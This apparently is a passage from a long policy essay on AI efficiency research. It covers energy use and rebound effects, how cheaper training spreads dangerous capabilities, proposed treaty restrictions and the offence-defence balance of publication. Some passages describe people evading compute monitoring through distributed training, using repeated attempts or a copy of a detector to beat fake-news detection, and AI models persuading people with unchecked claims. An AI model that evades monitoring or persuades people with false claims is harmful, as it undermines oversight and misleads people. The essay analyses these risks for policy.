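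The programming task used about 3,500 times as much energy as the Gemini prompt, but this comparison exaggerates the difference. The server in Luo's test served one user and kept drawing power while the agent waited for tests to run. A commercial service could process other people's requests during those waits. The tokens for the mathematics problem would have taken about 2.7 watt-hours instead of 87 at the rate the same server achieved with 16 requests a second.

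That estimate is probably too low, because long answers still use a lot of energy on busy servers. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) tested 86 open-weight models under heavy load. In the longest answers, the last tokens took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as the first, because each request's cache grows and leaves room for fewer requests at once. Among models that solved more than 80 per cent of a set of competition problems, the chips used 1.5 to 50 watt-hours per correct answer.

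Many open-weight models let the user switch reasoning on or off, so Yang and Armour could measure its effects. Reasoning multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average and raised the overall test score by a median of 4.5 points out of 100. The score fell in 8 of 44 comparisons, partly because models reached the length limit before answering.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy policy, describes a similar spread across the industry. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, it estimates that video, reasoning and agent tasks use hundreds or even thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

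### The rebound effect

When something becomes cheaper, people tend to use more of it, which cancels part or all of the saving. Economists call this the *rebound effect*. In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons described an extreme case in which more efficient steam engines made coal so much more useful that Britain burned more of it.

How large the effect is depends on the *elasticity* of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 per cent. Suppose an efficiency method divides both the energy and the price of a task by k. People then ask for k^ε times as many tasks, each of which needs 1/k as much energy:

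new total energy ÷ old total energy = k^ε ÷ k = k^(ε−1)

The table applies this to a tenfold efficiency gain. Its last column shows the percentage of the expected saving that is lost, the measure used in *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025).

| Elasticity | Number of tasks | Total energy | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | Falls by 68 per cent | 24 per cent |
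| 0.8 | 6.3 times as many | Falls by 37 per cent | 59 per cent |
| 1.0 | 10 times as many | No change | 100 per cent |
| 1.2 | 15.8 times as many | Rises by 58 per cent | 165 per cent |

Studies of whole economies mostly find that rebound cancels only part of the energy saving expected from greater efficiency. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* describes a simulation in which a 5 per cent efficiency gain lost 30 per cent of the expected saving in the short run and 50 per cent in the long run. A study of Spain put the long-run loss at 87 per cent. AI could differ because it is a young technology and people are still finding uses for it.

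The formula assumes that price falls by the same proportion as energy use, which is often wrong. Yang and Armour compared chips with the same output, which cost $24,000 to $34,000 to buy and $500 to $1,700 a year to power. Suppose electricity makes up 10 per cent of the price of an answer, and a new chip cuts power use tenfold without working any faster or costing more. The price then falls by only 9 per cent. Even with an elasticity of 1.2, total energy use falls by 89 per cent, because such a small price cut adds little demand. A program such as FlashAttention saves chip time as well as electricity, so it lowers the price much more and produces a larger rebound.

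The formula also assumes that operators can meet all demand, which they often can't at present. The IEA expects the shortage of fast memory for AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027. If an operator has more requests than its chips can handle, it will use a faster program to serve waiting customers, and its servers will still draw about as much power as before. Total energy falls only when the operator can switch machines off or avoid buying new ones.

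### What the electricity totals show

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's consumption, according to Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports that their consumption rose 17 per cent in 2025, to 485 terawatt-hours, and that consumption in data centres built mainly for AI rose 50 per cent. Total electricity demand grew 3 per cent, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The agency expects data centres to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030.

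The IEA says the energy needed for a given AI task fell at least tenfold a year over the same period. If that applied to everything AI data centres did in 2025, a 50 per cent rise in electricity use would mean 15 times as much work. Major providers reported only about three times as many active users, so most of the growth would have to come from heavier use by each person. The calculation is crude because these centres also train models, and nobody publishes complete statistics on AI use. But simple questions clearly don't explain the total, since the IEA calculates that answering every ordinary internet search with a simple AI query would take less than 4 terawatt-hours a year.

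*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that cheaper computing has consistently led to new applications and larger models, and that savings will become harder to find as hardware and cooling approach their physical limits. Google's data centres support the point about cooling, since overhead there adds only 9 per cent to the electricity the machines use. But the rise in total energy use doesn't prove that efficiency caused it, because we can't tell from the total what would have happened without the efficiency gains. Companies were also investing hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres, and models had become useful for tasks they could not do before.

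Older data-centre figures show that efficiency gains can slow the growth of total energy use without stopping it. According to *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026), data-centre work grew by 340 per cent while energy use grew by only 20 to 70 per cent, so each unit of work needed 61 to 73 per cent less energy. Without this improvement, the same growth in work would have raised energy use to 4.4 times its starting level. Some of that work was done only because computing had become cheap, so the real saving was smaller.

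*Expert Assessment* (2025) cites a finding by Meta that its electricity demand for AI kept rising despite large efficiency gains, because the gains encouraged new uses. Meta's engineers could see which projects became worthwhile, so their account is better evidence of a rebound than a national total. But the account doesn't establish how much of the growth in demand came from the efficiency gains.

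### How strongly demand responds to price

The best data on elasticity come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. Several companies often host the same open-weight model there at different prices. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compared daily use of the same model across these companies, so differences in quality between models could not distort the result. When a company's price was 1 per cent lower, its customers used about 1.1 per cent more tokens.

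If the elasticity of the whole market were 1.1, efficiency would raise total energy use slightly. Demirer and colleagues conclude that it is substantially smaller, because many of the extra customers had left another company that hosted the same model, which adds nothing to the total. They also conclude that efficiency probably doesn't increase total use in the short run. They leave the long run open, since a firm may take years to build products around cheaper AI.

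A sale in the summer of 2026 provides a second test. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of Luna, the cheapest version of its GPT-5.6 model, by about 80 per cent and that of Terra, the mid-range version, by 20 per cent. A temporary discount on OpenRouter brought the total reductions to 90 per cent for Luna and 60 per cent for Terra. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that use of Luna rose 13.8-fold and use of Terra 5.6-fold, while use of Sol, the undiscounted version, rose by about a tenth. Taken at face value, these figures imply price elasticities of about 1.1 for Luna and 1.9 for Terra.

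Again, much of the increase came from customers switching models. The two models' share of all tokens on the site rose by 7.1 percentage points, and 5.3 of those points came from OpenAI's competitors. Someone who replaces a large model with a small one such as Luna may use less electricity for the same number of tokens. The models had been on sale for less than three weeks when the discounts began, so some customers were probably still discovering them. Use kept rising after the temporary discount ended, which price alone can't explain.

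Buyers can also use savings to get better answers instead of more answers. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price developers paid per token stayed roughly constant during 2025, although the price of any given level of ability fell steeply. Many developers had moved to more capable models. An elasticity measured on one model does not capture this move. Nobody has measured how total energy use responds over several years.

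### What publishing a method changes

A secret efficiency method saves energy only in the company that has it. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of using GPT-5.6 Sol to find unnecessary steps in its serving software, part of the work behind the July price cuts. Rivals can learn from such an account where to look for savings, but they would have to write and test their own changes. When a developer publishes the improved files, others can adopt them at once. Yang and Armour found that models whose developers had released 8-bit weights alongside the usual 16-bit ones used 27 per cent less chip energy in the 8-bit format, with almost no change in test scores.

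But wider adoption also means a larger rebound. Suppose all AI services use 100 units of energy in total, and a company that does a fifth of the work finds a way to halve its energy use and costs. If it keeps the method secret and its prices unchanged, demand stays the same and total energy use falls to 90 units. If it publishes the method and every company adopts it and halves its prices, total energy use depends on the price elasticity of demand. The total falls to 71 units at an elasticity of 0.5 and to 87 at 0.8, but rises to 115 at 1.2. In this example, publication saves more energy than secrecy only if the elasticity is below about 0.85.

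Publication gives people far more for the electricity they use, so the comparison should include more than energy. At an elasticity of 0.8, users get 74 per cent more answers for 13 per cent less energy than before. At 1.2, they get 2.3 times as many answers but use 15 per cent more energy. Whether the extra energy is worthwhile depends on the value of the answers and how clean the electricity is.

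### Public figures for buyers and regulators

Publishing measurements can save energy without making AI cheaper. Yang and Armour compared 82 combinations of model and reasoning setting, and for 61 of them, another combination scored at least as well with less energy. Those 61 typically used 2.6 to 4.8 times as much energy as the best alternative. In the most extreme case, IBM's Granite 4.2 with reasoning used about 27 times as much energy as Google's Gemma 4 without it, and scored slightly lower.

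A buyer can't find these differences from token counts alone, because ranking by token count put 18 to 24 per cent of pairs in the wrong order. But the energy ranking of models was almost the same on four kinds of hardware, so a buyer could use a published ranking even with different chips. The buyer would still need to try the models on their own work, since a model may do well on a benchmark and badly at, say, summarising medical records.

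Comparing energy figures also requires knowing what each one includes. *TokWatt* (2026) is an open database of AI energy figures, covering uses from chat answers to agents, that labels each figure with what it includes. Researchers can measure the energy use of open-weight models themselves, but for closed models they depend on what the company discloses. The IEA has called for more systematic disclosure because it needs better data to forecast demand.

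Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation that includes the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". A provider that doesn't know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources it used. The requirement appears in a list of details about how the provider developed the model, and the Act doesn't state whether the figure must also include the energy used to answer questions.

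Providers must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, but they don't have to publish it. The separate information they must give companies that build products on their models doesn't have to include energy use. A hospital choosing between OpenAI's and Google's models therefore has no right to know how much energy each consumed. Free and open-source models are exempt from both disclosure duties unless the Act classes them as posing systemic risk.

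## How efficiency gains bring dangerous capabilities within reach

Efficiency gains lower costs for people who want to misuse AI as well as for everyone else. Savings in training matter most here, because people who can afford to train a capable model of their own don't have to accept anyone else's safeguards. Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the process with a simple model:

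performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

The inner function, f_h, turns money into computation, or *compute*. For example, if a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, $1 million buys at most 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations. The outer function, f_a, turns those operations into performance, such as how accurately a language model predicts text. Cheaper chips improve f_h and better training methods improve f_a. Together, they cut the cost of training a program to classify images in a standard test with 93 per cent accuracy from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

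Efficiency gains have two effects. A given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it (the *access effect*). Someone who spends the same amount as before gets a better model (the *performance effect*).

### Who reaches a capability first

Pilz and colleagues apply the model to three kinds of developer: large companies at the frontier, firms with moderate budgets, and individuals or small groups. An AI system gains some "Capability X" once its performance passes a threshold. At first, nobody can afford to train such a system. One round of improvements brings it within the large company's budget, a second within the moderate firm's, and a third within even an individual's. By then the large company has systems far above the threshold.

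A large developer will usually be the first to reach a dangerous capability, and others will follow as costs fall. Specialised models can be an exception. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3, a language model from the same year, and similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

The example depends on three assumptions, and Pilz and colleagues relax each of them. One is that budgets stay constant, but the leading companies have spent more and more, which extends their lead. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million by 2023. Another assumption is that people can use only models they have trained themselves, but many rent access to a company's model or download an open-weight one, and some might steal the weights.

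The remaining assumption is that everyone has equal access to improvements, which depends partly on what companies publish. A company that keeps a better training method secret improves its own models without lowering anyone else's costs, while publishing the method improves f_a for everyone who can use it. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training in 2019 but revealed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues concluded that the leading companies' methods were spreading mainly through leaks, employees who changed jobs and independent discovery.

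### What defenders can do in the interval

Defenders can prepare during the time between when a developer discovers a dangerous capability and when malicious users get access to it. The developer can tell the government what its model can do and use the model to find and repair weaknesses. Governments can tighten controls on laboratory equipment and require companies that make DNA to screen their orders. None of this happens if the developer doesn't test for the capability and so doesn't know it has appeared.

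The PHP emergency shows how such an interval can help. In Hacktron's tests after the patch, open-weight models could not yet adapt an exploit to a new server. Operators who patch before those models catch up will be safe from the flaws, but servers running old, unsupported versions of PHP may remain vulnerable.

A better model does not always give defenders an advantage. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. The leading developer's advantage also shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so the best developers had little left to gain, while others could still catch up. A large company's main remaining advantage is then that it can run more copies of its model.

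### How soon others can afford the same model

Suppose a model with a dangerous capability costs $100 million to train today, and the compute it requires falls by a factor of r each year. If chip prices stay the same, someone with a smaller budget can afford it after:

years = ln($100 million ÷ budget) ÷ ln(r)

The table uses three published estimates of r.

| Budget | 3-fold fall a year | 6-fold fall a year | 60-fold fall a year |
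|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.6 years |
| $1 million | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.1 years |
| $10,000 | 8.4 years | 5.1 years | 2.2 years |

Cheaper chips shorten these times. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations per dollar on machine-learning chips doubles about every two years. At the slowest rate in the table, this would bring the model within reach of a $1 million budget after 3.2 years instead of 4.2.

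The same formula gives the effect of publishing one method. If a method halves the compute needed and nobody else would have found it, publishing it brings each date forward by ln(2) ÷ ln(r) years. This shift is smaller when the field is already moving faster. It is about 7.6 months at the 3-fold rate, 4.6 months at the 6-fold rate and 2 months at the 60-fold rate.

The effect is even smaller if another group would probably have found the method anyway. At the 3-fold rate, a developer with $1 million would reach the capability after about 50 months without the method and 43 months with it. If another group would have published the same method within three years, the first publication doesn't change that date, because the developer would have the method by month 43 either way. If the other group would have taken four years, the first publication lets the developer reach the capability about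 five months earlier. But someone already close to the threshold may benefit from even a short head start. The calculation also leaves out further savings that other researchers may find sooner by building on the method.

### Why estimates of the rate differ

The 3-fold figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023 that developers had tested on how well they predicted text. Their starting point was a known formula for a model's prediction error:

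error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. To represent better methods, they let N and D grow by a fixed percentage each year, as if later developers had larger models and more text than they really did. They then found the growth rates that best fit the results. The compute needed to reach a given error halved about every 8.4 months, with an uncertainty range of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year, usually rounded to 3. Their data covered only *pre-training*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

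Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at the 6-fold figure. Most tests are useful for only a year or two before models do too well on them, so the team combined 1,324 scores from 38 tests into one scale of capability for 179 models. They then assumed:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

In this equation, k measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of a developer's methods and data. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With an average k of 0.168, the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

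The weak point is k, because measuring it requires models of different sizes trained in the same way, and the team had enough data for only three families of four models, all from Meta. Llama 2 gave a 4-fold fall a year and Llama 3.1 gave a 20-fold fall. Including the margins of error, the results ranged from no improvement to a 50-fold fall a year.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supports an international treaty to restrict AI development, and a high rate helps its case. For each level on a capability index, its researcher fitted a trend line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached that level with less training compute than any before them. A weighted average of the lines gave a 60-fold fall in the compute needed each year, while the median gave 16-fold. The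 researcher's own forecast for the following year was about 20-fold, well below the headline figure, with a likely range of 2 to 200.

The MIRI figure is higher partly because it includes *post-training*, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason or follow instructions. It also measures how few resources others need to match an existing ability, which reflects the access effect more closely than the pace of the best models does.

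But trend lines fitted to only a few models can produce absurd results. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the training compute needed for the same performance would fall more than 200 million-fold in a year.

*Distillation*, training a small model on a larger one's outputs, can also inflate the estimates. DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the language model BERT and took 3 per cent as much compute to train. The 3 per cent leaves out the compute used to train BERT, which had to be trained first. As with the price estimates, models trained on the test questions can also make progress look faster than it is.

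The Epoch AI article compares the studies and offers a guess that required compute falls about 10-fold a year, with a likely range of 2- to 50-fold. It tentatively attributes much of the fall to better training data. If that is right, published algorithms explain less of the trend than the estimates seem to imply, and access to a strong model matters more, since people can train on its outputs.

These studies count operations, so they largely miss methods that save time in other ways, such as FlashAttention. The time it saves is in addition to the efficiency gains they measured.

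### How closely open-weight models follow

Releasing a model's weights shortens the interval, because nobody has to train the model again. Given the lag Epoch AI measured in 2025, defenders had at most about a year before people could run a similar model on a consumer graphics card.

Leading companies are even closer to one another. Ho and colleagues found that the ten most capable models were within about 0.2 units of each other on their scale. The frontier was advancing by 0.55 units a year, so the gap equaled four or five months of progress. If any company in that group released its weights, the public would be only months behind the leader, no matter how much training cost. Open-weight developers have sometimes come this close too. According to Epoch AI, China's DeepSeek nearly matched OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months, using less training compute.

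A gap in test scores can also overstate how far behind a determined user is. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that people can partly make up for a weaker model by letting it work longer or try more often. With a technique that combines many attempts, an open-weight model with 4 billion weights performed as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek's V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

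Cheaper serving can therefore help attackers too. If PagedAttention lets a server handle three times as many requests, an attacker can make three times as many attempts for the same money. The extra attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds and the attacker can recognise the successes. An attacker can easily test an exploit on a copy of the target program, but testing a design for a biological weapon would require slow and dangerous experiments.

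### The case for restricting efficiency research

The strongest case for restriction concerns governments' ability to stop dangerous training. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide, so governments could ban training runs above a certain amount of compute and monitor large data centres. Running a trained model takes only a few chips, so its use is much harder to control.

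*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that better training methods undermine a limit on training compute in two ways. The permitted amount of compute may become enough to train a dangerous model, so governments have to keep lowering the limit. Eventually, people may also be able to train dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. In the extreme case, one consumer graphics card would be enough, and controls based on compute would probably be useless.

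If regulators set the limit at a tenth of the compute a dangerous model needs today, better methods would lower the requirement to that limit in about 25, 15 or 7 months at the rates in the table above. A training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need only eight, running for the same length of time, after 6.5, 4.0 or 1.7 years. These projections assume a constant rate, which becomes less likely over longer periods.

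Barnett considers progress in methods almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget a published technique, whereas governments can, at least in principle, trace smuggled chips or change a bad policy. Nobody knows in advance which improvement will make limits on AI unworkable, so he recommends that governments act early to keep restraint possible. He also expects that holding back AI for more than a few months would require some restrictions on research.

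MIRI's draft of an international treaty shows what such restrictions might look like. *Article VIII* defines a category of Restricted Research, which includes:

- better methods for creating frontier models, if they improve the models' capabilities or the efficiency of developing, deploying or using AI
- distributed training, which divides the work among clusters in different places, and training methods designed for consumer hardware
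- research into forms of AI other than machine learning
- more efficient AI chips and better ways to make them

An agency created by the treaty would class each restricted activity as Controlled or Banned. Controlled research could continue, but governments would monitor it and make it available to the agency for review. Countries in the treaty would have to prevent Banned research and could not publish or otherwise share it.

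FlashAttention would probably count as restricted because it makes training frontier models more efficient. PagedAttention is harder to classify, since it makes models cheaper to deploy but does not help create them. In both cases, the agency would decide whether researchers could still publish.

A publication ban could also face a legal challenge. Notes accompanying *Article VIII* describe a 1979 case in which the magazine The Progressive planned to publish the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb. The US government dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether treating such information as secret from the moment it is created violates the right to free speech.

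Nick Bostrom worries that openness could tighten the race between developers, which is another reason for caution. Suppose a company is a year ahead of its rivals and wants to pause for six months to make a powerful model safe. It can do so and still release first. If published methods reduce its lead to two months, the same pause puts it four months behind, and it may decide not to pause.

Bostrom saw this as a longer-term danger and expected openness to be mostly beneficial at first. But he wrote in 2016, before language models could produce working exploits. His longer-term concern is now more relevant to research that helps build the most powerful models. A method that makes a small translation model cheaper has little effect on the race to build more powerful ones.

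### Arguments against restriction

Better methods also help the companies best placed to build defences. Ho and colleagues estimate that improvements in methods and data alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year with no extra compute, more than half of the frontier's yearly advance. A leading company can use a published efficiency gain to find vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. But this doesn't make anyone safer unless someone fixes the vulnerabilities, and maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the faults Anthropic reported to them.

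Secrecy is also hard to maintain when many groups can make the same discovery. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used to train their open-weight models. About half took no more compute to develop than GPT-2 took to train, or needed hardware no more powerful than eight NVIDIA H100 chips. FlashAttention's developers used the equivalent of about eight older A100s, which many universities could obtain.

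The list counts only reported experiments, so it omits failed attempts and methods that closed laboratories have kept private. It also doesn't account for the skill involved. Even so, withholding a method that took only eight chips to develop probably delays others much less than withholding one that required a large cluster.

A restriction that kept a faster training method from attackers would also keep it, and its savings, from universities and small firms. Barnett acknowledges that limits on research would delay AI's benefits as well as its risks, but considers some delay worth accepting for safer development.

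Finally, few methods save much compute on their own. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed well-known improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Their savings also overlapped, so that together they gave a 7.9-fold saving over an older type of model called an LSTM, compared with the 21.7-fold saving predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

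The team attributed most of the historical progress it could explain to the move from LSTMs to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes accounted for 88 per cent of the 3,360-fold gain the team reconstructed at 2023 levels of compute. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, so developers with the most compute gained the most. The dates calculated from frontier models may therefore be too early for someone with a small budget.

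The team extrapolated these results from experiments that used at most about 10¹⁸ operations to runs of around 10²³, or 100,000 times as many. A method that looks minor in a small test could also matter in a large one.

The argument that single methods matter little is convincing for an ordinary paper but weaker for publishing as a whole. If secrecy at every leading laboratory slowed the yearly fall in other developers' costs from 6-fold to 3-fold, a developer with $1 million would reach a capability that now costs $100 million after 4.2 years instead of 2.6, giving defenders about 19 more months. Nobody has measured how much of the yearly fall depends on publication, and rediscovery would make the true delay smaller. Even so, a government or laboratory choosing a general rule is making a much bigger decision than a researcher with one paper to publish.

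### Which methods help whom

A single rule for all efficiency research would treat very different methods alike. Some mainly help companies with millions of users, while others mainly help people without a large data centre.

| Method | Who gains most | Effect on access to dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Faster serving, such as PagedAttention | Companies with many users | Makes existing models cheaper to run and repeated attempts cheaper |
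| Weights with fewer bits | People with small machines | Lets them run larger open-weight models privately |
| Faster attention, such as FlashAttention | Anyone with suitable chips | Lowers training costs for leaders and followers alike |
| Mixture-of-experts models | Developers with many chips | Lowers the compute needed for each token, but the whole model still has to fit in memory |
| Distillation | People who can obtain a stronger model's outputs | Lets them reproduce some of its abilities without paying for its training |
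| Training on scattered or consumer hardware | People without a large cluster | Could let them train powerful models and avoid monitoring |

Faster serving is the easiest of these to defend. It lowers costs for many ordinary users, and someone who wants to misuse a model still needs to get one that has the dangerous ability. Large companies would have a strong reason to develop such methods privately anyway, so secrecy would mostly hurt smaller operators.

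Methods for training on scattered hardware deserve more caution. Training across clusters normally requires them to exchange huge amounts of data, which is practical inside one building but slow over the internet. Researchers have been finding ways to exchange data less often. This could let a group of universities combine their machines to train a model that none of them could train alone. It could also let people train such a model while keeping each cluster below the size at which governments monitor it. A company that already owns a giant data centre needs these methods less, so publishing them helps followers catch up more than publishing most efficiency gains does.

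Barnett notes that both frontier companies and smaller groups still publish this research. Governments could respond by limiting how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have, or by asking internet providers to look for the traffic such training produces. Lower memory limits would mean inspecting many more harmless machines, and skilled operators might still be able to disguise their traffic.

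## Why information that unlocks dangerous behaviour is a different case

An efficiency method reduces the resources needed for an existing ability, whereas a recipe for a dangerous capability provides the ability itself. Shevlane and Dafoe compare such publications by the *offence-defence balance* of the knowledge they contain, meaning how much it helps people who want to cause harm compared with how much it helps those trying to prevent it.

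Their framework covers only deliberate misuse. It leaves out the wider benefits of open science, such as economic growth, so a publication that increases misuse may still do more good than harm.

### What decides who gains more

The framework starts with *counterfactual possession*, or whether someone would have obtained the knowledge without its publication. If attackers would have discovered it themselves or got it from other attackers, publishing it does little extra harm. Defenders also gain little from reading what they already know. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that the defenders against AI misuse are sometimes large technology companies with many researchers, which are more likely than most attackers to make a discovery without help.

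The harm a publication can do also depends on whether people can understand and apply it. Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without money, equipment or further skills. Knowledge meant for defence can help attackers too. For example, someone who knows how a detection program works may be able to avoid it.

Publication can help defenders by attracting more people and money to the search for a solution. This helps most when a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody knows which one needs attention. If the way to misuse a technology is obvious, another warning adds little. A general warning may also be enough to attract support. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the UK government is putting £100 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab, with up to £200 million more from OpenAI and Anthropic. These funders presumably saw the need for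 the lab without published instructions for making a pathogen.

More effort helps only if a solution exists. Researchers have looked for an HIV vaccine for decades without finding one. Nuclear weapons are an even clearer case, because a blueprint for a uranium enrichment centrifuge doesn't help anyone build stronger bunkers.

Finally, defenders have to distribute the fix. A website's owner can fix it for every visitor with one change, but physical systems are harder to repair. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete fix was to replace the master-key system in each building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, although publishing such flaws was normal in computer security.

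### The people a publication helps most

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not skilled enough to discover it. They call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". A simple formula shows how it arises. Let a be the chance that a person can make the published method work, and d the chance that they would have discovered it anyway:

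increase in the chance of success = a × (1 − d)

Suppose a beginner has no chance of discovering a dangerous method, but a 5 per cent chance of making it work once it is published. Publication then adds 5 percentage points to the beginner's chance of success. A trained graduate has a 10 per cent chance of discovering the method and a 60 per cent chance of making it work, so publication raises the graduate's chance of success from 6 to 60 per cent, a gain of 54 points. A government laboratory could certainly make the method work, but it already had a 95 per cent chance of discovering it, so it gains only 5 points. These figures are invented, but they show why looking only at the most capable attackers, such as a hostile government, is a mistake, since they may not need the publication and many less capable people could.

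The form of a release also affects who can use it. A new scientific idea mainly helps experts who were already close to finding it themselves. Working code helps people who couldn't have written it, and trained weights help people who couldn't afford the training.

The harm from publishing dangerous information depends on how many of the people it makes capable of causing harm want to do so. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that people who want to carry out a biological attack rarely have the necessary expertise and resources. But Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, fears that AI could give that expertise to malicious people of ordinary ability.

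### A patch, a saving and a recipe compared

The table shows how the framework applies to a software patch, a method such as PagedAttention that makes models cheaper to serve, and a recipe for a dangerous capability.

| Factor | Software patch | Cheaper serving | Recipe for a dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have the knowledge anyway? | Often, since several people may find the same flaw | Large organisations probably would, while small groups might not | Some governments might, but most individuals would not |
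| Can attackers absorb and apply it? | Yes, if they can write an exploit or have a model write it | Yes, but they also need a model with a dangerous ability | It depends on how complete the recipe is and whether it needs laboratory work |
| Does publication draw effort to a solution? | Yes, because others can check the repair and look for the same flaw elsewhere | There is no new fault to repair | It can, though a general warning may do the same |
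| Does a solution exist? | Yes, the patch itself | Existing defences against the model still apply | Sometimes only a partial one, and sometimes none |
| What does the solution cost to spread? | Usually little, although some operators are slow to install it | Nothing new has to spread | Often a great deal, because people may need vaccines, new equipment or new habits |

Unlike information that unlocks dangerous behaviour, a patch fixes the flaw it reveals, and each installation leaves attackers with one fewer target. Speed of misuse alone might not separate the two, because attackers can now turn some patches into exploits within hours.

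After someone publishes a recipe for a pathogen with no treatment, everyone stays exposed until researchers find a defence and people adopt it.

Some dangerous information does have a quick remedy. If a particular prompt makes a hosted model give harmful answers, the company can fix the problem for all users, so coordinated disclosure can work much as it does for software. Publishing research on a disease might also be justified if scientists could develop a treatment quickly. So the subject of a publication matters less than whether the people at risk can protect themselves in time.

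### Attacks on social habits

Shevlane and Dafoe expect AI misuse to be harder to defend against than software flaws because it often exploits the way people deal with one another. Their main example is a fraud reported in 2019, where criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. People normally recognise colleagues by voice, and this habit is too useful to simply give up.

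A program that detects artificial voices would help only if someone ran it on ordinary calls. That could mean monitoring private conversations, paying for the computation and dealing with false alarms about real callers. A firm has simpler options, such as calling back on a known number before it sends money. But every firm has to adopt such a rule, and staff have to follow it even when the caller sounds like an impatient boss. The rule also doesn't protect a grandparent who hears what sounds like a grandchild asking for help.

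Detection can get harder as attackers adapt. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, partly so that defenders could learn to recognise its output. When they used a detector to remove the articles it recognised, the remaining articles were harder to detect unless they retrained the detector on many of them. An attacker with a free copy of the detector could filter articles the same way.

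Persuasion is a more demanding test of the claim. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with an audience of 6,923 people in the UK. In most of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI model without being told which, and then rated it again. The researchers compared their change in opinion with that of people who had chatted about something non-political.

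| Persuader | Average shift towards the proposal, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

The advantage also held for donations in another experiment, in which participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, they gave about 21 pence more after talking to an AI model and 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity.

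The models seem to have won by supplying more information. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply in less than a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models lost their advantage over the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was giving them false information.

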